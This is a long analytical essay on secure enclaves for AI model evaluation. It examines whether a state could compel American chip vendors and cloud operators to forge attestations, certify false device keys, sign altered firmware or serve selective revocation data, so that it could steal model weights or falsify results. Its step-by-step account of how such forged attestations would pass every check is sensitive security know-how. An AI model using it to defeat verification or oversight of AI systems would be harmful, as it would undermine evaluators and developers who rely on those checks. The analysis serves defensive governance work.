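# Secure Enclaves under One State's Law: Legal Compulsion of Chip Vendors and Cloud Operators

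## What an enclave attestation proves and who signs it

A secure enclave is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine (a computer imitated in software, which shares a physical server with others), whose memory the hardware isolates and encrypts to protect it from the operator of the physical machine. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment, and the wider practice confidential computing. For example, the messaging service Signal matches its users' contacts inside an enclave, according to *Confidential computing* (2025), a brief by Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

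Enclaves could let an outsider use or test an AI model without receiving a copy of it. The outsider's evidence that this arrangement holds is an attestation, a report signed by the hardware, and the chip's designer vouches for the signature. Most of these designers are American companies. United States law may be able to compel them to help the government in secret, or forbid them to serve a foreign customer, so the value of an attestation abroad depends on law as well as engineering.

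### Why a developer would keep the weights inside

The kind of model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A fairly short program uses the weights to turn a question into an answer, so anyone with a copy of the weights has, for practical purposes, the model. They can run it without paying, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

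The usual alternative is for the developer to keep the model on its own servers and answer questions over the network. This protects the weights, but the outsider sees only the answers and cannot tell whether they came from the model the developer promised. The developer can also read every question. That matters to a testing body, whose test loses much of its value once the developer has seen it, and to a government with files it would not show to a foreign company.

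An enclave permits a third arrangement. The developer puts encrypted weights on a machine that may belong to someone else, and the weights become readable only inside the enclave. The outsider's questions also enter encrypted. A program that both sides have inspected runs the model and releases only the answers. If everything works, the enclave protects each side from the other, and both from the cloud operator, the company that owns and runs the machine. Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so in practice the protection has to cover an NVIDIA chip as well as a central processor from, say, Intel or AMD, which means trusting two vendors.

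The relying party is whoever acts on an attestation. Foreign governments may want to run an American model on sensitive data, or check that a developer is keeping a commitment about which model it runs. A rival developer may have to release its own weights onto a machine it does not control, or accept a competitor's attestation as proof that the competitor is respecting a shared limit. International evaluators need to know that a test result came from the model it is supposed to describe, and that nobody read the test on the way.

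### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a developer has agreed to let an evaluation institute abroad test its model on a rented cloud machine. The encrypted weights are already on the machine's disk. The developer holds the decryption key and is the relying party at this stage. The sequence below follows the general scheme in the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

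1. The operator's software copies the agreed program into memory and hands it to the hardware. The hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program at all. This fingerprint is the measurement.
2. The developer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The chip assembles a report containing the measurement, the random number, the processor model, the firmware version, an identifier that the manufacturer gave to this particular chip, and a public key that the program has just generated. The chip signs the report with its device key, a secret key that sits in the hardware out of the operator's reach.
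3. The developer checks the signature. It then checks the certificate in which the vendor vouches for that device key, and follows the chain of certificates (each vendor arranges the intermediate keys in its own way) up to the vendor's root key, from which trust in every one of its attestations descends.
4. The developer compares the contents of the report with what it expects. For the firmware it needs verification data: certificates, lists of revoked keys and reference values, most of which the vendor publishes. The expected measurement of the program it can work out for itself, from source code that it and the institute have both read.
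5. Only if all of this agrees does the developer encrypt the decryption key with the program's public key and send it. The program unlocks the weights and the test can begin.

ANSSI points out that the program is unencrypted on disk before it starts, so an attacker could read any secret stored in it. Secrets therefore have to be sent after it starts, by a party that has already verified the enclave. The institute can run the same check itself before it sends in its questions.

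The fourth step is laborious, and a relying party may delegate it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, has a reference architecture that separates the attester (here the chip), the verifier that checks its report, and the relying party that acts on the result. A relying party that delegates the checking must also trust that the verifier is independent.

A valid attestation proves only that a key certified by the vendor signed a report containing a particular measurement, in response to a particular random number. It does not prove that the measured program does what it should, which someone has to check by reading the code. The measurement also may not cover all the code. ANSSI notes that the host can add memory pages after startup that no measurement reflects. The remedy is a chain in which each piece of software checks the next before launching it, but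 ANSSI found in October 2025 that customers could not audit this chain from end to end on any of the cloud offerings for confidential virtual machines. Operators often insert their own startup firmware and do not always release it for review.

A measurement of the program also does not cover the model weights it loads. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, a preprint from the Tyche Institute in Tallinn, tested a way to close this gap. On a single workstation, he used a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that records what a computer has loaded. He added a digest standing for the model to that record, then included a digest of the model's supposed output, with a fresh random number, in the signed report. When he changed the model digest, the signature stayed valid but the record no longer matched the reference. Replaying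 an old report failed the freshness check, and so did presenting a forged output under a genuine report. The protocol worked as designed, but no real chip or model took part, and the "model digest" was a label rather than a hash of actual weights, so the experiment is no evidence about the strength of hardware. It does show that the institute should ask for a report that covers the weights and the result as well as the program.

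### Three things that can fail

Confidentiality fails when someone who should not read the weights or the test data reads them. For weights, the loss is permanent and may go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Integrity fails when the report or the result is false. A different model may have answered, or the program may have run on an ordinary machine with no enclave. This harms whoever acted on the report, such as a government that believed a rival was observing a limit. An integrity failure can also cause a confidentiality failure. In the example above, a forged attestation would persuade the developer to send its decryption key to a machine where the operator can read everything.

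An operator can always end availability by switching off the machine, as ANSSI notes before concentrating on the other two properties. A customer who keeps the decryption keys with a separate provider, so as not to trust the cloud operator with them, depends on two infrastructures and the link between them, and the failure of any one halts the system. Verification data can also go out of date. In the scheme that Sokolov proposes, an attestation counts as expired if the vendor's endorsement, a reference value or a signing key has lapsed, even when the chip works properly. A vendor that stopped publishing this data could therefore leave a careful relying party unable to verify machines that still ran.

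A government that wanted to read a model's weights or falsify a result would need to keep the company's help secret. It would not need secrecy to cut off a foreign customer, who would usually notice.

### Why every relying party trusts the vendor

An enclave's trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the enclave to be safe. Enclaves are designed to shrink this base by removing the cloud operator's software from it. That leaves the code inside the enclave and, beneath it, the processor, its memory encryption and the firmware that the vendor writes and signs. ANSSI calls this lower layer the manufacturer's part. A user can rewrite or replace the enclave code but must accept the lower layer as the vendor supplies it.

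A better protocol would not remove this dependence. A remote relying party cannot inspect the chip. It receives only data, and it can tell a genuine enclave from a program imitating one only by a signature from a certified device key. Anyone who holds such a key outside the hardware can sign any report, and the report will pass the checks in steps three and four. The vendor decides which keys to certify and which firmware to sign. If it certified a false key, the relying party could not detect this through the cryptographic checks.

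According to ANSSI, device keys have leaked through physical attacks on chips and through weak cryptography. When the agency wrote, Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, had no profile covering this kind of remote execution, and none of the main platforms had gone through such an evaluation. Trust in the manufacturer's layer rested on the vendors' own documentation and on outside researchers looking for flaws.

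ANSSI sorts possible attackers into four groups: other customers on the same server, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the machine, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. The last group includes anyone able to obtain a copy of the keys stored in the hardware, and attackers "with a very high power to coerce suppliers". The agency explains that enclaves assume an uncompromised manufacturer, so their threat model explicitly excludes this last group, including states that can compel a vendor. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from their security targets.

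The Swiss NCSC is less worried. It accepts that enclaves replace dependence on the cloud provider with dependence on the hardware vendor, and that the two could in theory collude to compromise a computation, but it judges that such collusion would be extremely difficult in practice and even harder to keep secret. This is persuasive for two companies conspiring on their own initiative, because each would be risking its business and either could expose the other. It is less reassuring where one government has authority over both, because the companies would not need to agree on anything and would be legally bound to silence. They would still have to do the technical work, which may be considerable. The brief names the American vendors and clouds but does not discuss whose law applies to them.

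Sokolov aptly compares attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators can trust because a party other than the airline built and sealed it. Attestation likewise separates the party that vouches for the machine from the party that runs it. If one state can give orders to both, the separation still protects against the operator's own misconduct, but much less against that state. Sokolov acknowledges that attestation moves the question of trust to the vendor rather than settling it.

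### Whose law the companies answer to

A few companies make up most of this market, and all but one of those in the table are headquartered in the United States.

| Company | Part in an enclave | Home state |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Chip vendor (SGX, TDX) | United States |
| AMD | Chip vendor (SEV) | United States |
| NVIDIA | Chip vendor (graphics processors) | United States |
| Arm | Designer of processor architecture (CCA) | United Kingdom |
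| Amazon | Cloud operator, and designer of its own Nitro system | United States |
| Microsoft | Cloud operator (Azure) | United States |
| Google | Cloud operator (Google Cloud) | United States |

Intel, for instance, is a Delaware corporation with its head office in Santa Clara, California, according to the cover of its quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q* (2026). These companies also have staff and subsidiaries in many other countries, whose courts can give them orders. But the home state has leverage that other states lack, because it can reach the directors, the engineers and probably the root keys.

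The table's British entry, Arm, adds less diversity than it seems to. Arm generally licenses its designs to other firms, which make the chips and would normally provide their keys, so an Arm-based processor from an American company would have an American signer. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves rest on a system that Amazon designed for its own cloud. Amazon is therefore both vendor and operator, and the independence in Sokolov's comparison is absent.

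Some operators are based outside the United States. NCSC mentions Alibaba in China, and smaller specialists such as Decentriq and CYSEC in Switzerland and enclaive in Germany. But changing the operator does not change the chip vendor, so a European cloud that runs its enclaves on Intel processors still gives customers attestations that end at Intel's root key.

### Washington's stake in Intel

The United States both makes the laws that bind Intel and owns a large share of the company. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in total, for a stake that Intel put at 9.9 percent. The money came from subsidies Intel had already won: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a programme called Secure Enclave. Despite its name, that programme funds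 chipmaking for the US government and is unrelated to attestation.

The US government's stake in Intel is now smaller than the headline figure. Intel issued about 275 million shares to the Commerce Department when the deal closed and put the rest in escrow, to be released as Intel earns the Secure Enclave money (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*). On 27 June 2026 the escrow still held 143 million shares (Intel, *Prospectus Supplement*, 2026). In August Intel sold new shares to the public for $23 billion (Intel, third-quarter results, 2026). That total means that the banks took up their full option and that about 5.29 billion shares were outstanding. If Commerce has sold none of its shares, it held about 5.5 percent of Intel outright after the sale, and slightly more since then as shares have left escrow. Counting the shares still in escrow,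 its stake would be about 8 percent.

The terms Intel published give the government few formal rights as a shareholder. It has no board seat and no rights to information or governance, and it votes with the board, with limited exceptions. Kasanmascheff describes these exceptions as covering, among other things, votes that could jeopardise the funding agreement or Intel's relationship with Washington, which leaves some room for interpretation. The government also holds a warrant for about 241 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its chip factory business falls below 51 percent. None of these terms lets the government see or direct what Intel signs.

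The way the government obtained the stake is more troubling for a foreign relying party than the stake itself. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing to undo the deal. His complaint cites Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned that if the board refused, there could be consequences he could not predict. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated better terms, got the money sooner and gave Washington a financial interest in the company's success. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026, according to *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026). Intel and the government have stayed close. Before the August share sale, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who approved of the idea, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's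 stock sale* (2026).

A government can have this kind of influence without owning shares. Kasanmascheff reports that when NVIDIA reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, the company said that input from senior US officials had given its board confidence that his return posed no national security risk. The two episodes suggest that a government can get a lot from a chip vendor through pressure alone, without relying on its legal powers. Neither involved signing keys or firmware, and neither is evidence that anyone has asked a vendor for a false attestation.

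## What a chip vendor could be made to do

If a government ordered a vendor to help it deceive a relying party, the help the vendor could give would depend mainly on which secrets it still holds after a chip leaves the factory. Whether any law permits such an order is a separate question. Vendors have published enough to establish whether they still hold some of these keys, but for others outsiders have only the company's assurance.

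### The keys each vendor holds

Intel sells SGX enclaves, which protect part of an application, and TDX enclaves, which protect a whole virtual machine. It runs one certification service for both. In the original SGX design, each processor carries two secrets in its fuses, which are memory that the factory can write only once. Intel generates the provisioning secret in its own key facility and keeps a copy so that its servers can later recognise the chip. The seal secret protects data that enclaves store on disk. According to early accounts of the design, the chip generated this secret internally so that Intel would never know it.

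Intel still stores a copy of each processor's Provisioning Root Key, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers that the company first published in 2021. Intel uses this copy to derive the chip's device key, which it calls the Provisioning Certification Key, and issues a certificate for it. The chip derives the same key from its own fuses. An Intel-written program on the machine then uses the device key to certify another key, which signs the attestations.

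Intel's certificate specification (2020) describes the rest of the chain. One intermediate authority certifies device keys for single-processor machines, and another certifies them for machines with several processors. A root authority certifies both, and its own certificate expires at the end of 2049. Each device certificate carries an identifier for the chip or machine. Intel's first attestation scheme instead used group signatures, which prove that a genuine chip signed a report without revealing which one.

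Machines with several processors, which are common in AI data centres, have to behave as one, so their processors generate new root keys together when someone assembles the machine. They send the provisioning keys, encrypted, to Intel's registration service, which derives and certifies a device key. Intel stores the provisioning root keys if the owner registers the machine directly, but discards them as soon as it has derived the device key if the owner requests the certificate by another route. The certificate's CachedKeys flag records whether Intel stored the keys. A relying party can insist on machines whose flag reads "false", but Intel sets the flag, and the keys pass through its servers on either route. Johnson and colleagues say that a machine can use only one registration service at a time because of this exposure.

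A customer, Anandakumar, asked on Intel's support forum why these keys had to leave the machine, and whether sending them gave Intel the source of the seal keys. An Intel employee replied that only the provisioning root keys go to Intel and that the seal root keys stay on the machine. Intel's glossary is less clear. According to it, both kinds of key are derived from a single "platform key", but this key alone cannot unseal an enclave's data.

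Intel says that it removes all traces of the seal secret from its systems after burning it into the processor's fuses. This is a weaker assurance than early accounts gave, because it implies that Intel once had the key. The statement comes from a support article for customers unable to validate how Intel keeps the key private, and the article gives them no way to check the procedure it describes. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel no longer publishes anything about the provisioning root key, and older documents said that Intel kept its copies in a protected data centre, in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them.

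AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines, has a shorter chain. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules and uses it only to sign an intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key certifies each chip's device key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which signs attestations directly. The chip computes its VCEK by applying a one-way function to a secret in its fuses and its firmware version numbers. A firmware update gives the chip a new device key, which an attacker who stole the old one cannot work out.

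AMD's key distribution service supplies a certificate for a particular chip at a particular firmware level, according to the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*. When AMD releases new firmware, it has to certify keys that did not exist when the factory made the chips. AMD could in principle collect each new public key from the chip, but *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), a study of AMD's key derivation, describes customers fetching certificates simply by sending AMD a chip's 256-bit identifier. This suggests that AMD retains the chip's secret, or something from which it can compute the chip's keys.

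AMD also offers cloud operators a substitute device key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which identifies the operator instead of the chip. Under AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), operators request both the certificates and the underlying key material ("hash sticks") from AMD's service, so AMD must hold that material at least when issuing it. A report can be signed with either the VLEK or the chip's own key, according to *SNPGuard* (2024), a paper on checking these reports with open-source tools.

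NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode on its data-centre graphics processors since the H100. The factory writes a private key unique to each chip into its fuses, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. Firmware signed by NVIDIA uses this key pair to establish the key that signs attestations, and the certificates chain up to an NVIDIA root certificate. NVIDIA has no evident need to keep the private key, because a certificate requires only the public key, but outsiders cannot confirm that it keeps no copy.

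| Secret | Who holds it after manufacture | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intel provisioning root key | The chip and Intel | Intel's engineers state it |
| Intel seal root key | The chip | Intel's assurance that it deletes its copy |
| Provisioning keys of Intel machines with several processors | The machine, and Intel after direct registration | Intel's documentation and a flag that Intel sets |
| AMD per-chip secret | The chip and probably AMD | Inference from how AMD issues certificates |
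| AMD operator key (VLEK) | The operator's chips and AMD | AMD's issuing process |
| NVIDIA per-chip private key | The chip | NVIDIA's word |

### Certifying a key that belongs to no chip

In compelled signing, a state forces a company to sign something it otherwise would not. The simplest form needs none of these per-chip secrets. The state generates a key pair on an ordinary computer, and the vendor issues a device certificate for it, using only the intermediate key that it uses every day to certify chips. The root key can stay in its vault, because it has already been used to sign the intermediate key's certificate. With the device certificate, the state can sign any report it likes.

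Producing a false attestation report takes no special hardware. Debian's *fake_certs.go*, a test file for software that checks AMD attestations, defines a signer that holds a private key and an imitation of AMD's whole certificate chain. In normal use, a verifier rejects reports signed this way because the imitation chain does not lead to AMD's real root certificate. If AMD signed the false certificate itself, the chain would lead to that root and this check would pass.

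The relying party would have little sign that the certificate names a nonexistent chip, because outsiders have no list of real ones. The IETF page on AMD's service describes no way to list chips through its interface, so a client can only ask about chips it already knows of. The vendors also keep no public log of device certificates. Because AMD's service covers every chip at every firmware level, one more certificate would not stand out by volume.

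### Handing over a real chip's secret

A vendor that has kept a per-chip secret can derive a real chip's device key and give it to the state. The state can then forge attestation reports that come with a genuine certificate for a chip that somebody bought and installed, so the vendor does not have to certify anything new.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract one such secret, the seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their device keys. AMD's design is supposed to confine this seed to the boot ROM, the code built permanently into the chip, and to give later stages only a derived value that works for one firmware version. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the researchers combined a flaw in how the boot ROM decrypts firmware with missing protections against writing to the fuses. Anyone who holds the seed can forge reports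 at any firmware version on the affected parts, so AMD cannot stop them with an update in the usual way. A vendor that had its own copy of the seed could forge the same reports without an attack.

A state that obtained Intel's copy of a provisioning key could use it only to impersonate an enclave. The key would not let it read what a genuine enclave was doing, because the processor encrypts enclave memory with other keys. The state would still have to steer the relying party to the impostor.

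### Signing altered firmware

A chip vendor could be made to write and sign altered firmware that runs on the real machine. This firmware might copy out an enclave's memory or write a false measurement into an attestation report. The vendor already has the key it uses to sign ordinary updates, but it would also need engineers who can modify difficult code without breaking it. Someone would then have to install the firmware on the right server, so the state would need the operator's cooperation or its own access.

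Version numbers offer limited protection here because the vendor chooses them. The relying party checks the firmware version in the report, and on AMD the version also helps determine the device key, but a second build with the same number would have the same reported version and device key. A hash of the firmware would differ between the two builds. Intel's TDX reports include a hash of the main TDX software module, and NVIDIA's include hashes of the graphics processor's firmware. However, reports identify the central processor's microcode, the lowest layer of updatable code, only by a version number.

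Intel could also alter something much smaller, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which is the program that uses the device key. The program can obtain the key because Intel signed it. Under the original SGX rules, the hardware derives keys of this type from the signer's identity, the product number and the version, not from the program's exact contents, so that Intel can update the program without losing the key. A modified copy with the same signer and numbers would presumably obtain the key too, and could then certify an attestation key that someone made outside any enclave. The state could run that copy on one SGX machine of its own without touching the target's.

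SGX guards against an accidental version of this. Debug mode lets a developer look inside a running enclave, so the hardware always mixes the debug setting into the derived key. Otherwise, if a debug build with Intel's production signature leaked, anyone could use it to extract provisioning keys from the chips that accepted it. The rule cannot stop Intel from deliberately signing a production build that misuses the key.

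### Keeping a flaw quiet, or misinforming one customer

A vendor that learns of a serious flaw could be made to keep it secret and leave it unfixed. This takes almost no work, and from outside it looks much like the months-long delays that vendors routinely ask of researchers while they prepare a patch. Until the flaw becomes public, relying parties' checks still pass, because the vendor decides which firmware counts as current. As the title of the Milan paper implies, a machine can prove that it is up to date and still be insecure.

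A vendor that keeps quiet about a flaw at a government's request leaves every customer exposed, including that government, and the secrecy lasts only until someone else finds the flaw.

A state could make a chip vendor target one customer by giving that customer different verification data. Intel signs its tables of acceptable firmware versions with a key separate from those that certify chips. A state could compel Intel to use that key to sign a special table that lists an old, vulnerable version as acceptable, or to leave a stolen device key off the revocation list that one customer receives. The state could then use an attack that everyone else had already defended against.

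Getting the special data to the right customer is harder than signing it. Intel's service does not require a subscription key to request a device certificate, so Intel may not know who is asking. Many cloud machines use a local cache instead of contacting Intel directly. Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* describes one that serves certificates and revocation lists from its own database. Whoever runs the cache, usually the cloud operator, can choose which valid documents each customer sees but cannot forge them. A state with authority over both companies could have the vendor sign the special data and the cloud operator deliver it.

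Revocation leaves better evidence than any of the vendor's other powers. Intel's revocation lists carry a serial number and dates. If two customers compared their copies and found different lists under the same number, both with valid signatures, they would have proof that Intel had issued both. NVIDIA's customers may have less to compare, because NVIDIA also runs an online service that checks attestations for them and returns a verdict. If compelled, NVIDIA could return a false verdict to one customer and true ones to everyone else.

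The vendors also write much of the checking software. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives Intel's libraries as an example, though it lists tools from trusted projects outside the vendors too. Its system reports a hash of the checking code to the relying party, which can then see which code produced the verdict. That would expose an unfamiliar checker, but not a false certificate given to a checker that works correctly.

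### A false certificate in use

In the earlier example, a developer is about to release its weights for an evaluation abroad, and a state wants them. Under a secret order, the vendor has certified a key that the state generated. The state has also obtained the encrypted weights from the operator's disk and, with the operator's help or by interfering with the network, has redirected the developer's connection to a state server that has no enclave.

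The state's software fills in a report with an invented chip identifier and a public key whose matching private key the state holds, then signs the report with the falsely certified key. The developer then runs its usual checks.

| Check | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the report | Passes | The certificate contains the matching public key |
| Certificate chain | Passes | The vendor's real intermediate key signed the certificate |
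| Revocation list | Passes | The vendor has not revoked the certificate |
| Random number | Passes | The state's server received it and copied it in |
| Firmware version | Passes | The state wrote in the newest one |
| Program measurement | Passes | The state calculated it from the same source code as the developer |

The mathematics works correctly throughout, but the assumption that the system certifying hardware keys is secure has failed. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for their own verifier. The developer sends its decryption key, and the state unlocks the weights. If the state then runs the agreed program faithfully, the institute gets accurate results and neither the institute nor the developer sees anything wrong, although the state can also read the institute's questions.

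Requiring a second attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor would not protect the developer's weights. The state can attach a genuine NVIDIA processor, which correctly attests that it is protecting its link to the program on the central processor. But the state controls that program, and the weights pass through it before they reach the graphics processor.

An out-of-band check, which does not rely on the vendor's signatures, has a better chance of exposing a forged report. The report contains a chip identifier. If the developer has a list of the chips in the operator's data centre, perhaps from purchase records or an earlier visit, the invented identifier will not be on it.

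The state could respond by copying the identifier of a real chip on the list. The vendor would then have to certify a different public key for a chip that already has a certificate at that firmware level. A developer that had saved the original certificate, or the real chip's public key, would see two public keys for one chip, which the vendor could not easily explain. To avoid this, the state would need the real chip's device key. If the vendor could supply it, the identifier, certificate and public key would all match, and the developer would need another way to confirm that it was connected to the machine in that building.

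Few relying parties can check even the chip identifier. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) discusses using that identifier to tie an attestation to the operator's infrastructure, or having a separate party certify where the machine is. The identifier approach did not yet exist when the paper appeared, and cloud operators would have to extend their attestation features to support it. On AMD, reports signed with an operator's VLEK make the check harder still, because that key identifies the operator rather than the chip.

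### Cost, insiders and traces

No vendor publishes how many people it would take to do any of this, so the estimates below are inferences from the work involved.

| Power | Work for the vendor | People who would have to know | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | Little | A few with access to the issuing system, and lawyers | One certificate, shown to the target |
| Real chip's secret | Little, if the vendor kept it | A few with access to the key store, and lawyers | An internal access record |
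| Altered firmware | Weeks or months of engineering | Developers, testers and signing staff | A signed file on every machine that runs it |
| Silence about a flaw | Almost none | The security response team | None until someone else finds the flaw |
| Selective verification data | Little to sign, more to deliver | Signing and publishing staff | Conflicting signed documents |

Sending altered firmware to every customer is the riskiest choice for a state that wants to stay hidden. Thousands of machines hold a copy, and researchers can extract it, compare it with the previous version and run it in a laboratory years later. The code itself is evidence of what the change was for. A vendor can reduce the risk by sending the altered version to only one machine, but it must still do the engineering work, and the file would still be evidence if someone found it.

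A false certificate appears only in the exchange with its target, so researchers elsewhere never receive a copy. The target might not keep it once the checks have passed. Even a target that did would have trouble proving it false, since it looks exactly like a true one. Proof would require showing that the chip does not exist or has another key, and the vendor has the most complete records of its chips and their keys.

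Physical protections do not guard against false certificates either, because issuing one does not require opening a chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware used to verify AI agreements should be tamper-evident, on the model of nuclear inspections, because making it tamper-proof against a state is unrealistic. This seems right for attacks on chips, but inspecting the seals would not reveal a false certificate.

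### What stands in the way

A vendor has strong reasons to refuse. Customers buy enclaves because they trust the vendor's signature, and a proven forgery would damage that trust for every chip the company has sold. Foreign governments and cloud operators would have a reason to buy elsewhere, if they could. The vendor would probably fight such an order in court, or at least warn the officials seeking it how much damage would follow if the forgery were discovered. It is less clear how much this would deter a state, because the company would bear most of the loss and secrecy makes any loss less likely.

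Internal controls may be a more practical obstacle. Hardware security modules prevent an employee from taking a signing key, and companies commonly require several people to approve its use. But these controls do not stop a company from using its own key, and a false device certificate needs only an ordinary signature from the intermediate key. Record-keeping could matter more. Intel's glossary describes a registration service that checks each processor against a database of hardware key certificates. A certificate with no matching processor might therefore fail an internal reconciliation, and the people carrying out the order would have to falsify the database as well or involve more staff, any of whom could leak the order.

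Outside researchers are good at finding flaws in chips and firmware. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, they disrupted the power supply of AMD's security processor to get at the firmware and secrets behind its device keys. Mark Ermolov, a software engineer, has extracted a root key from an Intel processor, according to heise online. Vendors also give some outsiders access. Google reviewed Intel's TDX 1.5, although the source code of MCHECK, which checks the memory configuration before the protections start, was not available. This scrutiny makes it riskier for a state to use altered firmware, but it does not help detect false certificates, because these researchers have no access to the vendors' issuing records.

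Published attacks also give a state less reason to compel a vendor. A state that can use one to forge attestation reports from an affected Milan processor doesn't need AMD's help on that hardware. It could also try to steal the weights directly from the developer. Compulsion is most useful against new, well-maintained chips with no known flaw, which are also the ones that careful relying parties choose.

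### Crypto AG and Dual_EC

No chip vendor is publicly known to have forged an attestation or certified a false device key for a state. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a false certificate leaves little trace. States have worked through suppliers of security products before, and two cases are well documented.

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, drawing on an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the machines rigged so that they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought the equipment. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

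The Crypto AG case weakens the argument from commercial damage. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, and newspapers aired allegations of rigged machines during the 1990s, yet the company kept selling for two more decades. The case also shows that a state can keep such an arrangement secret, even from most of the company's staff. But the CIA owned Crypto AG, so it did not have to compel an unwilling company with other shareholders and a large business to protect. Few of Crypto AG's customers could test how its machines worked, whereas researchers around the world take Intel and AMD processors apart.

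Dual_EC was a random number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2006, with the National Security Agency (NSA) closely involved in its design. Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but reversing the multiplication is infeasible. It takes its output from *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*. If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*, they can recover *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the bits that the generator drops. They can then multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*, which gives them the next secret number and so every later output.

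Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, but the generator stayed in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC and later withdrew it. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made Dual_EC the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied that it had ever intended to weaken its products.

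Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knew *d*, and nothing public suggests that it compelled RSA. If the reporting is right, money and influence over a standard were enough. Of the vendor's powers, Dual_EC most resembles silence about a known flaw, which outsiders may also exploit. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorised code into its firewalls. Researchers found that Juniper had been using Dual_EC with its own value of *Q*, and that an intruder had replaced this value in 2012, which would have let the intruder read customers' encrypted traffic. Outsiders could discover the weakness because the constants were in a published standard and in software anyone could buy.

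## What a cloud operator could be made to do

A cloud operator supplies much of the software around an enclave and owns the server and the building, but it cannot certify a device key or sign processor firmware. A state could order it to hand over data it already holds, or to break into the enclave for data it does not hold. Enclaves protect well against a demand for stored data, but much less well against an operator that attacks them.

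### Handing over stored data

Suppose a state orders the operator in the earlier example to disclose everything it has about the evaluation. The operator can copy the disk, but the weights on it are encrypted and the developer holds the key. The questions and answers that crossed the network are encrypted too, and so is any copy of the enclave's memory. The state would get the agreed program, which is stored unencrypted on the disk, and the operator's records of who rented the machines, for how long, and how much data went in and out. It might learn from these that a test took place.

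An order to attack the enclave would require the operator to alter code, issue a false verdict or fit equipment to a server, all without the customer noticing. ANSSI judges that enclaves are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes "targeted, active attacks". It advises customers who fear such attacks to move to a provider they trust, or to use dedicated machines in a place where they control physical access. An operator under a secret order, even an unwilling one, poses the same threat to the customer as a hostile administrator.

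### The code that starts the virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine starts its firmware first, then a bootloader, then the operating system's kernel, and finally the customer's program. The chain of checks therefore has to begin with the firmware, which the operator supplies in the large clouds.

ANSSI did not name the operators when it found that none of their offerings let customers audit the whole chain, but it listed the places where the chain breaks:

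- Operators often withhold the firmware, or do not let customers add a certificate to it for checking the next step.
- Customers cannot always sign the bootloader or kernel with a certificate of their own.
- The later measurements go into a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module. Customers cannot review its code, and some operators run it outside the confidential virtual machine altogether.
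- The checks usually stop once the kernel is running, before the customer's program starts.

A rogue administrator could use any of these gaps to insert code of their own, according to the agency.

Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared the three largest clouds in detail. They assumed that the hardware vendor is trustworthy and the operator is not, then asked what a customer could verify. All five offerings they studied required customers to trust the operator.

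| Offering | Operator's start-up code | Customer's operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, on AMD | Open source, so customers can reproduce its measurement | Outside the attestation; a closed Amazon tool modifies it before launch |
| Microsoft, on AMD | Closed | A virtual TPM inside Microsoft's closed code measures it |
| Microsoft containers, on AMD | Closed | Microsoft supplies it, also closed |
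| Google, on AMD | Closed; customers can only compare it with Google's published value | Outside the attestation, unless the customer trusts Google's virtual TPM |
| Google, on Intel TDX | Closed; customers can only compare it with Google's published value | Google's closed firmware measures it into registers that Intel's hardware reports |

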